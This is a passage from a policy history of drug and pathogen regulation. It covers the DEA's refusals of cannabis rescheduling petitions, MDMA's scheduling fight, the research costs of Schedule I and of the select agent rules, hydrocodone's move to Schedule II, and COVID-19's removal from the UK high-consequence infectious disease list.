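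The next petition was filed in 2002. The DEA denied it by letter in June 2011 and published the letter as *Denial of Petition To Initiate Proceedings To Reschedule Marijuana* (2011). The D.C. Circuit (2013) upheld the denial, again deferring to the DEA, and found substantial evidence that adequate and well-controlled studies of efficacy did not exist.

Bryan Krumm filed another petition in December 2009. The DEA's *Denial of Petition To Initiate Proceedings To Reschedule Marijuana* (2016) shows a similar timetable. The DEA took seventeen months to ask the health department for an evaluation, the department took about four years to provide it, and the DEA took another year to refuse the petition. Cannabis again failed all five parts of the 1992 test. The evaluation also covered a 2011 petition from two state governors, Lincoln Chafee and Christine Gregoire, and the DEA refused both petitions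 in 2016.

| Petition filed | Outcome | Time taken | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Refused in 1989 and 1992; upheld in 1994 | 22 years | No accepted medical use |
| July 1995 | Refused in March 2001 | 5 years 8 months | High potential for abuse; no accepted medical use |
| 2002 | Refused in June 2011; upheld in 2013 | About 9 years to the refusal | High potential for abuse; no adequate, well-controlled studies |
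| December 2009 | Refused in July 2016 | 6 years 7 months | High potential for abuse; failed all five parts of the test |
| 2011 | Refused in 2016 | About 5 years | High potential for abuse; no accepted medical use |

### Was the test circular?

Critics say that placing a drug in Schedule I prevents it from meeting the requirements for removal. They were right about the 1988 criteria, which required wide use by doctors, because the law forbids doctors to prescribe Schedule I drugs.

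Bonner's test removed that contradiction but left a similar problem in practice. A petitioner now needed controlled trials to move a drug out of Schedule I, and the schedule's own registration and security rules made those trials harder to run. The rules were meant to keep the drugs from being diverted to street sale, and they did not make trials impossible. The court rulings don't show how much research the rules prevented.

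The requirement for reproducible chemistry was harder to meet. The chemistry of cannabis varies widely from strain to strain, so Kreit argues that the plant as a whole could never pass, however many trials researchers ran. A petition for one standardised strain might have done better. The FDA noted in its 2015 evaluation that it had assessed cannabis broadly, rather than by strain, because the petitioners had asked it to.

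The DEA answered that it held cannabis to the same standard as any other medicine, and Bonner set out the case in *Marijuana Scheduling Petition; Denial of Petition; Remand*. Several studies the petitioners cited had tested pure THC, the main active chemical, rather than the plant. State programmes in the 1970s and 1980s had given cannabis to patients alongside their usual medicines and lost much of the data. Three studies did find that heavy doses lowered pressure in the eye, but only for short periods. Bonner also distrusted patients' own accounts. Robert Randall, who credited cannabis with saving his sight, had taken standard glaucoma drugs continuously since 1972, so nobody could tell which had helped.

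Much of this is persuasive as a description of the evidence in 1992. But it doesn't answer the charge of circularity, because critics would expect the evidence to be thin. THC itself better supports the DEA's position. Pure THC in a capsule, sold as Marinol, had become an approved medicine in Schedule II while the plant stayed in Schedule I. This shows that a company with a standardised product could get through the process, although a plant that anyone can grow has no such sponsor.

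The DEA also cited the health department, which recommended Schedule I in 2001 and 2015 and whose scientific findings were binding on the DEA. This support was weaker than it looks because the department used the DEA's five-part test in 2015, so its agreement partly reflected the DEA's own definition. The health department wrote its own test in 2023. According to the Justice Department, under that test a drug already in medical use needed only "some credible scientific support" for one of its uses.

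The DEA's other defence was the treaty, which the agency thought prevented it from moving cannabis to Schedule III or lower. But the treaty did not prevent a move to Schedule II, which Young had recommended.

The evidence had improved by 2017, a year after the last of these refusals, when the National Academies found conclusive or substantial evidence that cannabis or its active chemicals relieve chronic pain, nausea from chemotherapy, and spasticity as reported by patients with multiple sclerosis. The finding covers purified chemicals as well as the plant, so it doesn't prove that the DEA was wrong about the plant in 2016. But it suggests that Young's doctors were right about nausea and spasticity, at least for some form of the drug.

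### MDMA: in, out and back in

MDMA, later popular as ecstasy, was not in any schedule at the start of 1984. According to *Why MDMA Should Not Have Been Made Illegal*, hundreds of therapists were using it with thousands of patients for problems such as trauma and phobias. The evidence that it helped was largely anecdotal.

The DEA drafted a recommendation to place MDMA in Schedule I in January 1984 and sent it to the health department in March. Charles Tocus, the FDA official who reviewed it, searched the agency's files and found no mention of the drug. The department corrected some typographical errors and agreed with the DEA. Nobody there appears to have asked the therapists. Some of them wrote to demand a hearing after the DEA published its proposal in July.

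The dates below come from the First Circuit's ruling and from *Documents from the DEA Scheduling Hearing of MDMA, 1984-1988*, an archive kept by MAPS, a group that promotes psychedelic research.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1984 | The DEA proposes Schedule I |
| May 1985 | The DEA lists MDMA in Schedule I temporarily, under an emergency power that Congress created in 1984 |
| May 1986 | Judge Young recommends Schedule III |
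| October 1986 | Lawn rejects the recommendation and orders permanent placement in Schedule I, effective in November |
| September 1987 | The First Circuit strikes down the placement |
| 27 January 1988 | The DEA publishes MDMA's removal from Schedule I |
| 22 February 1988 | The DEA publishes its return to Schedule I |

Young heard 33 witnesses and concluded that MDMA met none of the three criteria for Schedule I. The DEA's lawyers accused him of bias. Lawn struck the accusation from the record as unfounded but still rejected Young's recommendation. He reasoned that a drug has an accepted medical use only if the FDA has approved it for sale, and the FDA had not approved MDMA.

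Lester Grinspoon, a Harvard psychiatrist who wanted to study MDMA, took the DEA to court. The First Circuit agreed with him that Lawn had used the wrong test. FDA approval is enough to show that a drug has an accepted medical use, but a drug can have one without being approved. The FDA can turn down an application because of missing patent information or a misleading label, and companies have little reason to apply for a drug that nobody can patent. Lawn's test would also have reduced the hearing to "an empty formality", because the drug's FDA status would have settled the matter before any witness spoke.

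The court rejected most of Grinspoon's other arguments. The judges upheld the finding of high abuse potential, which rested on MDMA's similarity to drugs already in Schedules I and II. They rejected his claim that the DEA had given too little weight to the obstacles Schedule I would create for research. They also left the definition of accepted medical use to the DEA. The agency produced the eight criteria it would later apply to cannabis, and 26 days after announcing MDMA's removal from Schedule I, it put the drug back.

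Two other appeals courts invalidated the temporary listing on procedural grounds, according to *United States v. Franz* (1993), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. The DEA therefore lost in court over both the temporary and the permanent listing, but MDMA still ended up in Schedule I.

MDMA's scheduling took about four years from first draft to final placement. Gettman's cannabis petition spent more than half that time at the DEA before the agency asked for a scientific evaluation. The two cases aren't fully comparable, because the DEA regarded MDMA as a new and growing problem and had reason to hurry. But the law provided an emergency procedure only for tightening control, so nobody could use it to seek a drug's removal from Schedule I.

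### Why the provisional placement lasted

The most basic cause was that the law did not make cannabis's placement provisional. MDMA's temporary listing had an expiry date, so the DEA had to extend it in June 1986 and issue a permanent rule that autumn. Egeberg's condition did not require any official to reconsider cannabis's schedule, whether or not the studies he had in mind were finished.

The DEA also defined the criterion that mattered most. When a court rejected its definition in the MDMA case, the agency wrote a new one and reached the same result. It did so again when a court questioned parts of the new definition in the cannabis case. The DEA's own administrative law judges couldn't prevent this, because the agency's head could overrule them. DPA and MAPS, two groups that favour looser drug laws, examined five disputes and found that this had happened in three. Courts could find the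 DEA's reasoning faulty, but they deferred to agencies at the time and would not choose a schedule themselves.

The barriers to research probably mattered less at first than critics suggest. MDMA was unscheduled until 1985 and still had no controlled trials that satisfied the DEA, so Schedule I can't have been the only reason they were missing. No one was responsible for running them. When NIH needed to know whether recombinant DNA was dangerous, it had its own scientists test the polyoma virus, and they had an answer by 1979. The Controlled Substances Act left the equivalent work on cannabis to whoever was willing to pay for it. Egeberg had cited a void in knowledge in 1970, and in 2015 the health department still recommended Schedule I and wrote that "more research is needed".

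Each refusal also made the next one easier. When Stephen Zyskiewicz petitioned in January 2020, the DEA reissued its reasons from 2016. *Sisley v. DEA CA9 Petition for Review* (2021), which challenged the decision, points out that those reasons rested on Bonner's test from 1992.

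## 1986 to 2026: what strict classification cost research

When the DEA put MDMA in Schedule I in 1986, the psychiatrist Lester Grinspoon argued unsuccessfully in court that the agency had ignored how much this would obstruct research. Forty years later, nobody has a good estimate of how much research was lost, because much of it would be studies that scientists never attempted. The effect of strict pathogen rules on research is easier to estimate because Congress tightened those rules within eight months in 2001 and 2002, so researchers could compare the years before and after.

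### What a Schedule I researcher must do

In *Drug Control* (2024), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the steps for studying a Schedule I drug. The researcher gets approval from the state and from their institution, then applies to the DEA with a specific protocol. The FDA judges the protocol's scientific merit and the researcher's qualifications, while a DEA field office inspects the premises and checks the backgrounds of everyone who will handle the drug.

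Many of these duties also apply to Schedule II drugs. The first three rows below show the main differences under the Controlled Substances Act.

| | Schedule I | Schedule II |
|---|---|---|
| DEA registration | A separate registration for research | No separate one for a doctor already registered to prescribe |
| Review of the protocol | The FDA reviews it before the DEA decides | Not needed for registration |
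| Studying another drug | Another protocol for approval | Usually covered by the existing registration |
| Trials in people | FDA clearance | FDA clearance, with exemptions for some trials of approved medicines |
| Orders and stock | Official order forms and inventories | The same |

GAO interviewed two universities and two research institutes that sponsor studies of psilocybin, the hallucinogen in "magic" mushrooms. One university needed a separate licence for every building in a study. The DEA replied that moving drugs between buildings gives people a chance to divert them. Another organisation complained that the detailed requirements caused delays but did little to prevent misuse. The DEA said the longest delays usually came from incomplete applications. One interviewee thought the inventory rules were no more burdensome than ordinary laboratory practice. GAO warns that the sample is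 too small to represent all researchers. The sample also left out anyone the rules had deterred from entering the field.

GAO's counts of active research registrations are better evidence. The last column below is the total minus psilocybin.

| Fiscal year | All Schedule I drugs | Psilocybin | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 693 | 32 | 661 |
| 2019 | 820 | 47 | 773 |
| 2020 | 832 | 65 | 767 |
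| 2021 | 804 | 100 | 704 |
| 2022 | 819 | 148 | 671 |
| 2023 (to March) | 842 | 181 | 661 |

Psilocybin accounts for all of the growth between 2018 and 2023. It was in Schedule I throughout, so rescheduling can't explain why research on it grew more than fivefold. Two developers of psilocybin treatments for depression did report that the FDA had granted them "breakthrough therapy" status, which speeds up review of promising drugs. Schedule I evidently doesn't stop research that sponsors are keen enough to fund. But the counts don't show how much more research there would have been under Schedule II.

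Heroin has a recognised medical use in Britain and is in Schedule 2 there, whereas in 2013 cannabis, MDMA and psilocybin were in Schedule 1. Any hospital could hold heroin, but holding a Schedule 1 drug required a licence that took about a year to get and cost thousands of pounds. Heroin was therefore easier to study than these less dangerous drugs. Home Office data showed that only three of the country's several thousand hospitals had a licence, though some of the others would have had no interest in Schedule 1 research whatever the rules.

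Individual cases suggest long delays and high prices. A Canadian group spent more than four years getting approval to import MDMA for a trial in patients with post-traumatic stress disorder. A British team planning a psilocybin trial received a quote of at least £100,000 for 100 doses. Critics of the drug laws collected these examples. The schedule also can't be responsible for the whole price, because a small batch of any clinical-grade drug is expensive when no company sells it.

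Nutt (2015) goes much further in *Illegal Drugs Laws*, concluding that governments have in effect banned many drugs from research and treatment for over fifty years. David Nutt is a psychopharmacologist at Imperial College London who has long campaigned for reform. He and like-minded scientists argue that funders and ethics committees are reluctant to support research on Schedule I drugs because they assume the drugs must be exceptionally dangerous. If they're right, simpler paperwork would remove only some of the obstacles to research.

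Placing a drug in a strict schedule can also hinder research on its harms. *How can we facilitate research on the risks and potential benefits* reports that laboratories and health agencies have detected more than 1,400 new psychoactive substances since 2009. Many countries put such substances in their strictest schedules, sometimes without formally evaluating the risk. The paper warns that this may limit studies of addiction and poisoning as well as possible treatments.

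### Was psychedelic research already in decline?

The main historical objection to blaming Schedule I for the decline in psychedelic research is that the decline began before 1970. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects, Congress gave the FDA more power over trials of unapproved drugs and required companies to prove with well-controlled studies that a new medicine worked. Much of the early LSD research could not meet that standard, because patients could usually tell whether they had taken LSD or a placebo, and therapists often treated the drug as one part of a longer course of psychotherapy. Sandoz, the Swiss company that supplied LSD to researchers, withdrew it in the mid-1960s, and public funding later dwindled.

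This explains much of the initial fall, but legal controls may also have contributed, because Congress began to restrict hallucinogens in 1965. The 1962 law doesn't explain the decades of near-inactivity that followed very well, because companies tested many other psychiatric drugs under it, though they usually had patents that made the expense worthwhile. Schedule I probably did more to keep psychedelic research small after 1970 than to shrink it initially. But the lack of a sponsor with money would have had much the same effect, and the two can't be separated using the historical record.

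### Lighter duties without a new schedule

Congress has twice made Schedule I research easier without moving the drugs to another schedule. The Medical Marijuana and Cannabidiol Research Expansion Act of December 2022 gave the DEA 60 days to approve a cannabis research application or ask for more information. It let researchers make many changes to a protocol without new approval and gave growers a clearer route to supply them. HHS had dropped an extra review of privately funded cannabis studies in 2015, and the act barred the department from reinstating it.

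The HALT Fentanyl Act of July 2025, which put fentanyl-related substances in Schedule I as a class, went further because its research provisions cover every Schedule I drug. They apply to studies the FDA has cleared for trials in people, and to studies that HHS, the Defense Department or the Department of Veterans Affairs runs or funds. A scientist who already has a Schedule I or II research registration can start such a study 30 days after notifying the DEA. If the scientist has no registration, the DEA has 45 days to act. Colleagues can work under one registration, and an institution can use a single registration for related sites in the same city or county, which addresses the problem of the university that needed a licence for every building.

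GAO's figures end in March 2023, too early to show what either law achieved. The laws show that part of the burden that a strict schedule puts on research comes from duties that legislators can change without changing the schedule itself. But the 2025 law helps privately funded laboratory studies of unapproved drugs less, because they may not qualify for the faster route.

### Select agents after the anthrax letters

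A *select agent* is a pathogen or toxin that US law allows only registered laboratories and cleared staff to hold. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) traces the rules to 1995, when Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria. No law prevented him from owning the bacteria, and he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud for faking a laboratory's letterhead. Congress ordered controls in 1996. Stephen Morse, a CDC scientist, co-chaired the committee that designed them.

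The first rules covered only laboratories that shipped or received a listed agent. In 2001 somebody mailed anthrax spores to several addresses, causing 22 cases and five deaths. The FBI asked CDC which laboratories had the strain, but CDC's list was probably incomplete, because a laboratory that had kept the strain since before April 1997 and never transferred it did not have to register.

Congress closed that gap with the USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 and the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of June 2002. Laboratories now had to register even if they only possessed a select agent, and federal officials could inspect them. Staff who needed access had to submit fingerprints for a security check. The law barred several groups from access, including fugitives, people with serious criminal convictions and unlawful users of any controlled substance. By the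 end of 2012, more than 400 facilities had registered and the government had cleared over 13,000 people.

At first these controls were the same for every select agent. In 2009 a biosecurity advisory board recommended shortening the list or dividing it by risk, and the following year President Obama ordered it divided. Since 2012 the most dangerous agents have been in a stricter class called Tier 1. Laboratories that hold them must have three physical barriers and an intrusion alarm, keep assessing whether staff are suitable, and hold yearly briefings on insider threats.

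### Anthrax and Ebola research before and after

The best attempt to measure how much these laws hindered research is a 2010 study by Dias and colleagues. They examined published research on the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus before and after the laws, excluding work the rules would not affect, such as review articles. For comparison they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that often infects hospital patients and isn't a select agent.

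Research on the two select agents grew, with more papers published each year, new authors, and more institutions. But funding grew faster than the number of papers, so each million dollars produced fewer of them. Morse reports the figures below, except for the size of each fall, which is calculated from them.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
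| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (comparison) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University, who led the analysis, told Grant in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that the cost of research had risen perhaps fivefold for anthrax and twofold for Ebola. Those figures include the effects of factors that also made *Klebsiella* research more expensive. Dividing by the increase for *Klebsiella* leaves a rise of about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

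Even these smaller figures may overstate the effect of the rules, because the government greatly increased spending on biodefence at the same time. *Klebsiella* research had no comparable surge, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the funding from that of the rules. A sudden rise in funding can by itself lower the number of papers per dollar, because laboratories spend the money on buildings and new staff first and the papers appear years later. Morse adds that the study didn't account for the kind of research involved. If more of the money went to vaccine tests in monkeys, for example, each paper would cost more under any rules. Universities had also begun to charge more of their scientists' salaries to research grants.

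The gap between anthrax and Ebola is another reason for caution, since both came under the same laws. Ebola laboratories already had very strict containment, so the laws may have added less to their costs. Or anthrax may have attracted more of the new money because it was the agent in the letters. The study can't separate these explanations.

It did find two other possible harms to research. Authors left the select agent field faster than they left *Klebsiella* research, although some may have been graduate students who left after finishing their degrees. Collaboration between American and foreign scientists also shrank in the part of anthrax research that did not involve holding live, virulent bacteria, even though the possession rules should have mattered least there. Foreign collaboration on Ebola research grew.

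Interviews give a plausible account of where the money and time went. Scientists told Casman that they were spending research funds on guards, walls and security cameras, and some said paperwork had doubled the time their work took. Lisa Hensley, an army virologist, told Grant that in 1998 she got access to a maximum-containment laboratory in about a month. By 2010, a new colleague needed six to nine months just to enter the lower-level laboratory used for training. Hensley had also waited nine months for a virus sample from a soldier who died in Germany after falling ill in Afghanistan.

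Her experience reflects more than the select agent rules. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* explains that some government agencies added stricter security programmes of their own. Army scientists had to follow both sets of rules.

In a survey of select agent researchers in 2004 and 2005, about 40% said they had used research money for security upgrades and over 20% said the rules affected collaboration. These answers are evidence that the burden was common, but they don't measure its size. The evidence that the rules caused the loss of valuable microbe collections is weaker. Some scientists say curators threw collections away rather than register them, but Morse notes nobody knows how many would have disappeared anyway for lack of funds.

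### How an agent leaves the list

The 2002 law requires HHS to review its list at least every two years. HHS must consider how a pathogen or toxin affects people, how it spreads, and whether doctors can prevent or treat the illness. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) reviews a parallel list of agents that threaten animals and plants.

Regular review hasn't made removal quick. Wells, Grisham and Parker (2025), in *Trimming tiers*, trace the list from 46 agents in 1996 to 79 in 2008 and 66 in 2012, after the president ordered it shortened. (Morse puts the first list at 42.) The next large removal, of five agents, took effect on 16 January 2025, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024). Three were species of *Brucella*, the bacteria that cause brucellosis, and two were USDA agents.

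According to Bovine Veterinarian's *USDA proposes updates to registration list and regulations for "select-agent" pathogens*, USDA had proposed removing two of the *Brucella* species in an earlier review, but they stayed on the list. HHS gives the later history in the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024). In March 2020, CDC asked the public about removing the bacteria. Of 335 comments, 325 supported removing at least one species and two opposed it. A committee of government experts met seven times between June and December 2020 to consider the comments. HHS published a formal proposal in January 2024 and made it final that December. The removal took four years and ten months from the first notice, only six months of which were spent on the expert committee's review.

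HHS can add an agent to the list on short notice, but removing one can take years. It listed laboratory-made hybrids of the original SARS virus and the COVID-19 virus in November 2021, and published the final rule explaining why in March 2023. The difference in speed is reasonable because a delay in listing a dangerous hybrid could do more harm than a delay in removing *Brucella*.

Tier 1 has been even harder to leave. Between 2012 and June 2025, officials changed its membership twice, both times by adding an agent. Wells and colleagues call the arrangement a "regulatory one-way street" and attribute it to the lack of published criteria for moving an agent down. Treatments were available for 73% of Tier 1 agents but only 12.5% of other select agents, so an available treatment hasn't been enough to get an agent out of Tier 1. These figures don't show that officials ignore treatments, because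 governments are likelier to pay for drugs against the agents they fear most.

In one case HHS kept a placement that it agreed was too strict. The bacteria that produce botulinum toxin rarely cause outbreaks, and HHS concluded in 2024 that they "do not meet the standard of Tier 1". Nine of the 14 people who commented supported moving them out of Tier 1. HHS left them there because the toxin itself would remain in Tier 1, so laboratories would have had to work out which rules applied at each step of an experiment.

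Excluding a strain is a more precise remedy than removing a whole species, because scientists can study the excluded strain without select agent controls while the virulent form stays regulated. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Select Agents and Toxins Exclusions* lists weakened strains with the evidence for each. For weakened tularaemia bacteria, for example, it cites experiments in which researchers vaccinated mice with mutants and then exposed them to virulent bacteria. In 2012 HHS also excluded a milder variety of monkeypox virus but kept regulating the more dangerous one.

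But exclusion works only if laboratories can tell the varieties apart. During the 2022 mpox outbreak, many tests could not, so officials told laboratories to treat monkeypox virus of unknown type as a select agent. Diagnostic laboratories were exempt if they secured, reported and then destroyed positive samples.

### Costs and benefits side by side

HHS estimated the cost of registration as part of the *Brucella* removal. It assumed that a laboratory's safety officer spends 12 hours a week on registration for eight months, which comes to $29,069. This is probably too low because it covers only wages. When HHS estimated some of its own costs, it doubled wages to allow for benefits and overheads. Doing the same here would bring the figure to about $58,000, which still excludes guards, alarms and building work. In estimating CDC's savings, HHS wrote that staff spend three hours a week for six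 months reviewing an applicant's procedures, but its figure of $1,153 pays for only 18 hours.

By this accounting, listing *Brucella* had cost almost nothing. Of the 236 registered institutions, 112 held the bacteria, and 109 of those also held other select agents and would stay registered without it. HHS put the net saving to the government at $8,796. Yet livestock groups and scientists told HHS that the listing had held back vaccines and better diagnostic tests, and that fewer people were entering the field. A framework published by Pandora Report (2018) distinguishes direct costs from their indirect effects and the later consequences for biodefence, and HHS's dollar figures cover only the direct costs. HHS officials did discuss the wider effects, and APHIS, the USDA agency that reviews the animal and plant lists, says its working group considered whether a listing would seriously harm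 research.

Removing *Brucella* from the select agent list left the recommended laboratory precautions in place, including BSL-3 for work with cultures. Those precautions matter because brucellosis was once the most commonly recorded laboratory infection. The select agent rules had added security against theft and misuse, and HHS judged that the bacteria, which seldom kill people or spread between them, no longer justified that security.

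HHS says the benefits of the select agent controls as a whole "greatly exceed" the costs. Its main evidence is the damage from the 2001 letters, which included $2 billion in lost postal revenue and $3 billion for decontaminating postal buildings and buying equipment to sanitise mail. Registering all 236 institutions at $29,069 each would cost about $6.9 million, which would be worthwhile on those damage figures if it had even a 1 in 700 chance of preventing one such attack. That is a strong argument for registration, but it leaves out security costs and lost research. It also assumes the rules make an attack less likely, which nobody has measured.

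The record of thefts doesn't show whether the rules made theft less likely. Henkel and colleagues, cited by Morse, found no thefts among the 727 reports of losses and accidental releases that laboratories filed between 2004 and 2010. Investigators confirmed one loss in 3,412 shipments, and the FBI concluded that the courier's facility had destroyed the package. This is reassuring, but there are no comparable figures from before the rules. Registration also can't stop someone from isolating a pathogen that occurs in nature. And the Justice Department concluded that the spores in the 2001 letters came from a federal laboratory, where a registered institution and a cleared employee might have met most of the later requirements. The Tier 1 checks on staff address the danger from insiders more directly than registering buildings does.

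Most researchers who work under these rules accept the need for controls. In a survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the security check on staff as the most effective part of the rules. Many also worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers.

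## 1999 to 2020: lenient placements that were slow to change, and a downgrade that was reversed

While campaigners were trying to get cannabis out of Schedule I, another petition asked the DEA to tighten the controls on hydrocodone, an opioid painkiller. That change took fifteen years. Congress had split hydrocodone between two schedules in 1970. Hydrocodone alone went into Schedule II, and products that mixed up to 15 milligrams per dose with another active ingredient, such as paracetamol, went into Schedule III. A doctor could authorise up to five refills on a Schedule III prescription but none on a Schedule II one.

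The exception came to cover every hydrocodone product on the US market. All those sold before March 2014 were Schedule III combinations, according to the Drug Enforcement Administration's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2014). *Dramatic Drop in Hydrocodone Combo Prescriptions After DEA Rescheduling* (Mezher, 2016) reports that Americans filled 136 million hydrocodone prescriptions in 2013, out of just over 200 million for all opioids. The Hospitalist reports nearly 100,000 abuse-related emergency visits involving hydrocodone in one year. Oxycodone, which works in the same way, was in Schedule II both alone and in combination.

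### How hydrocodone reached Schedule II

The petition dates from 1999. The DEA asked the health department for an evaluation in 2004, and in 2008 the department advised leaving the combinations in Schedule III, which implied that it thought they were less likely to be abused than Schedule II drugs. The DEA sent more data in 2009 and asked again. The department still hadn't changed its advice in July 2012, when Congress ordered the FDA to hold a public meeting on the question.

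The FDA's advisers voted 19 to 10 for Schedule II in January 2013, and the health department agreed in December. It found that people were taking hydrocodone combinations in hazardous amounts, that significant quantities were being diverted from medical supply, and that many users took them on their own initiative. The DEA had also cited use on people's own initiative against cannabis, but it is better evidence about hydrocodone because doctors can prescribe hydrocodone, which gives users a lawful alternative.

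The DEA then took less than ten months. It proposed the change in February 2014, received 573 comments and no request for a hearing, and moved the combinations to Schedule II on 6 October. Just over half of the comments supported the move, but 32 of the 35 people who wrote as patients taking the drug opposed it.

Christopher Jones of the health department and two colleagues found that over the next twelve months, prescriptions for the combinations fell by 22% and tablets by 16% (*Report prescriptions for hydrocodone containing combination drugs drop*). The loss of refills accounted for 74% of the fall in prescriptions. Because tablets fell by less, the average prescription must have grown by about 8%, which suggests that some doctors wrote larger prescriptions to make up for the missing refills.

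Some patients switched to other opioids, but not enough to offset the fall in hydrocodone prescriptions. Prescriptions for other opioids rose by 4.9%. Based on 2013 totals, the two percentages amount to about 30 million fewer hydrocodone prescriptions and roughly 3 million more for other opioids. A separate study of 9.2 million insured adults, *Decline in opioid prescribing after federal rescheduling of hydrocodone products*, found that hydrocodone prescribing fell by 26% between June 2013 and June 2015. That period starts sixteen months before the rescheduling, which therefore can't account for all of the decline.

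The effect on patients is much less clear. Walley (2016), in *More restrictive DEA scheduling of hydrocodone combination products substantially reduced the number*, points out that Jones and colleagues had no data on pain treatment, addiction or overdose. A patient who stopped misusing leftover tablets and a cancer patient who couldn't get to a doctor for a new prescription would each appear as one fewer prescription. Anson, in *Major Decline in Hydrocodone Prescribing*, raised the possibility of unintended harm to cancer patients, but nobody has shown how common it was. The prescribing data therefore show that the schedule greatly affected how much hydrocodone Americans received, but not how much harm the fifteen-year delay did.

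### COVID-19 leaves the British high-consequence list

The United Kingdom keeps a list of high consequence infectious diseases (HCIDs), such as Ebola and Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS). The list determines how hospitals handle patients, whereas biosafety levels protect people in laboratories. The public health agencies of the four UK nations decide which diseases to list, with advice from expert committees. They added COVID-19 in January 2020 as a precaution, when early reports from Wuhan suggested the disease might kill a high proportion of patients. It stayed on the list for about two months.

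The listing had two main consequences for hospitals, according to an expert report for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). Ambulances had to take every confirmed case in England to one of four specialist centres, which together had 14 beds for airborne diseases. Staff in the same room as a possible or confirmed case also had to wear an FFP3 respirator, a close-fitting mask that filters fine airborne particles. Public Health England had taken that rule from its guidance on MERS.

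On 16 March a group from the four agencies unanimously recommended taking COVID-19 off the list, and the change took effect on 19 March. Two advisory committees, one on dangerous pathogens and one on new respiratory viruses, supported it. Public Health England's *FOI Why is COVID-19 not a High Consequence Infectious Disease (HCID)* (2021) explains how the group applied the six criteria.

| Criterion | Did it still apply in March 2020? |
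|---|---|
| Acute infectious disease | Yes |
| Typically has a high fatality rate | No; mortality was low overall |
| May lack effective prevention or treatment | Yes |
| Often hard to recognise and detect quickly | No; doctors knew the disease and had a good test |
| Can spread in the community and in hospitals | Yes |
| Needs an enhanced response | Yes, but the government now had a separate action plan |

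COVID-19 still met four of the six criteria, and officials don't require a disease to meet all six. The government's guidance page, *High consequence infectious diseases (HCID)*, lists one strain of bird flu while stating that nobody has seen it pass between people. The agencies could therefore have chosen to keep COVID-19 on the list.

They had good reasons not to. In its statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), NHS England cites estimated fatality rates of about 35% for MERS, 10% for SARS and 0.5% to 1% for COVID-19. The specialist centres also had too few beds. Soon after 5 March the country had 273 confirmed cases, while the network of specialist and infectious disease units held 35 inpatients and had about 43 beds ready. By 19 March hospitals had admitted nearly 2,000 patients. Sending every case to a specialist unit makes sense while officials can still contain a disease, but by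 then they couldn't.

The fatality criterion, though, measures the danger to each patient. Oddly, this means that a disease that kills one patient in a hundred but infects most of the country can fail it, even though it would cause far more deaths than MERS ever has. Full Fact's *Covid-19 may not be a “high consequence infectious disease”* explained that COVID-19 was still dangerous even though it no longer met the criteria.

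### The change of masks

The main complaint about the declassification concerns masks. Under new guidance on 13 March, six days before the declassification took effect, staff on general wards were to wear surgical masks when caring for COVID-19 patients and keep respirators for intensive care and for procedures thought to produce fine airborne droplets. The government had based the guidance on its plans for pandemic influenza instead of MERS.

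Officials justified the switch by assuming that the virus spread mainly through larger droplets and contact. They also cited evidence that masks and respirators had protected staff about equally well against SARS. This evidence came from a 2017 review that had only two small observational studies comparing them directly and described the evidence as sparse and inconsistent. Two Chinese studies had already found high levels of the virus's genetic material in hospital air. The day before Britain changed its guidance, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control recommended respirators as a precaution. The World Health Organization, like Britain, recommended surgical masks for routine care.

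Critics suspect that a supply shortage drove the decision. A submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) notes that on 3 March the national stockpiles held 67.86 million surgical masks and only 2.59 million items of respiratory protective equipment. The National Audit Office reported in November 2020 that clinicians also feared supply was the reason. But the shortage doesn't prove the motive, and the expert report to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the reason for the switch was still unclear four years later.

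CATA, an alliance of professional bodies that campaigned for respirators, says that officials ignored competent advice and that the Inquiry declined to receive its evidence. Patient Safety Learning reports that CATA treats the declassification and the weaker protection as closely linked. They were linked in practice, because the HCID guidance on protective equipment stopped applying once COVID-19 left the list. But the Inquiry's experts concluded that officials could have removed COVID-19 from the list and still required respirators. That seems right, because the case for removal rested on bed numbers, fatality rates and testing, none of which affects how well a surgical mask stops an airborne virus.

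### What officials reconsidered, and what they didn't

COVID-19 never went back on the list. The guidance page, last updated in March 2025, still gives the reasons from March 2020 and records no later reassessment of the disease against the criteria. Officials have since removed mpox too, one group of strains at a time between June 2022 and February 2025.

The committee that wrote the mask guidance did reconsider it, but slowly. In December 2020, after the more transmissible Alpha variant appeared, Public Health England's members of the committee asked for respirators in routine care of COVID-19 patients. The committee refused because it saw no evidence that the variant spread by a different route. In May 2021 Public Health England proposed respirators for poorly ventilated areas, and the committee again decided that no change was needed. A month later, new guidance let hospitals use respirators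 where a local assessment found an unacceptable remaining risk. The national guidance did not recommend them for infections that spread mainly through the air until March 2022.

The delay may have harmed the health of some staff, but the size of the effect is uncertain. One English teaching hospital switched its COVID-19 wards from surgical masks to respirators, and researchers estimated that infections caught on those wards fell by 52% to 100%. They compared the periods before and after the switch, so other changes could explain part of the fall. Staff also caught the virus from colleagues and from patients nobody knew were infected, and respirators reserved for known cases would not have prevented that.

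The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its findings on healthcare in March 2026. Its *Module 3 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* calls the initial infection guidance "flawed" because it did not properly consider how much the virus spread through the air. The summary does not criticise the HCID decision. According to the BMA's *‘Almost superhuman’ staff saved NHS from Covid disaster, inquiry finds*, the Inquiry also found no conclusive evidence for giving all healthcare staff FFP3 respirators, which disappointed the BMA, the doctors' union.

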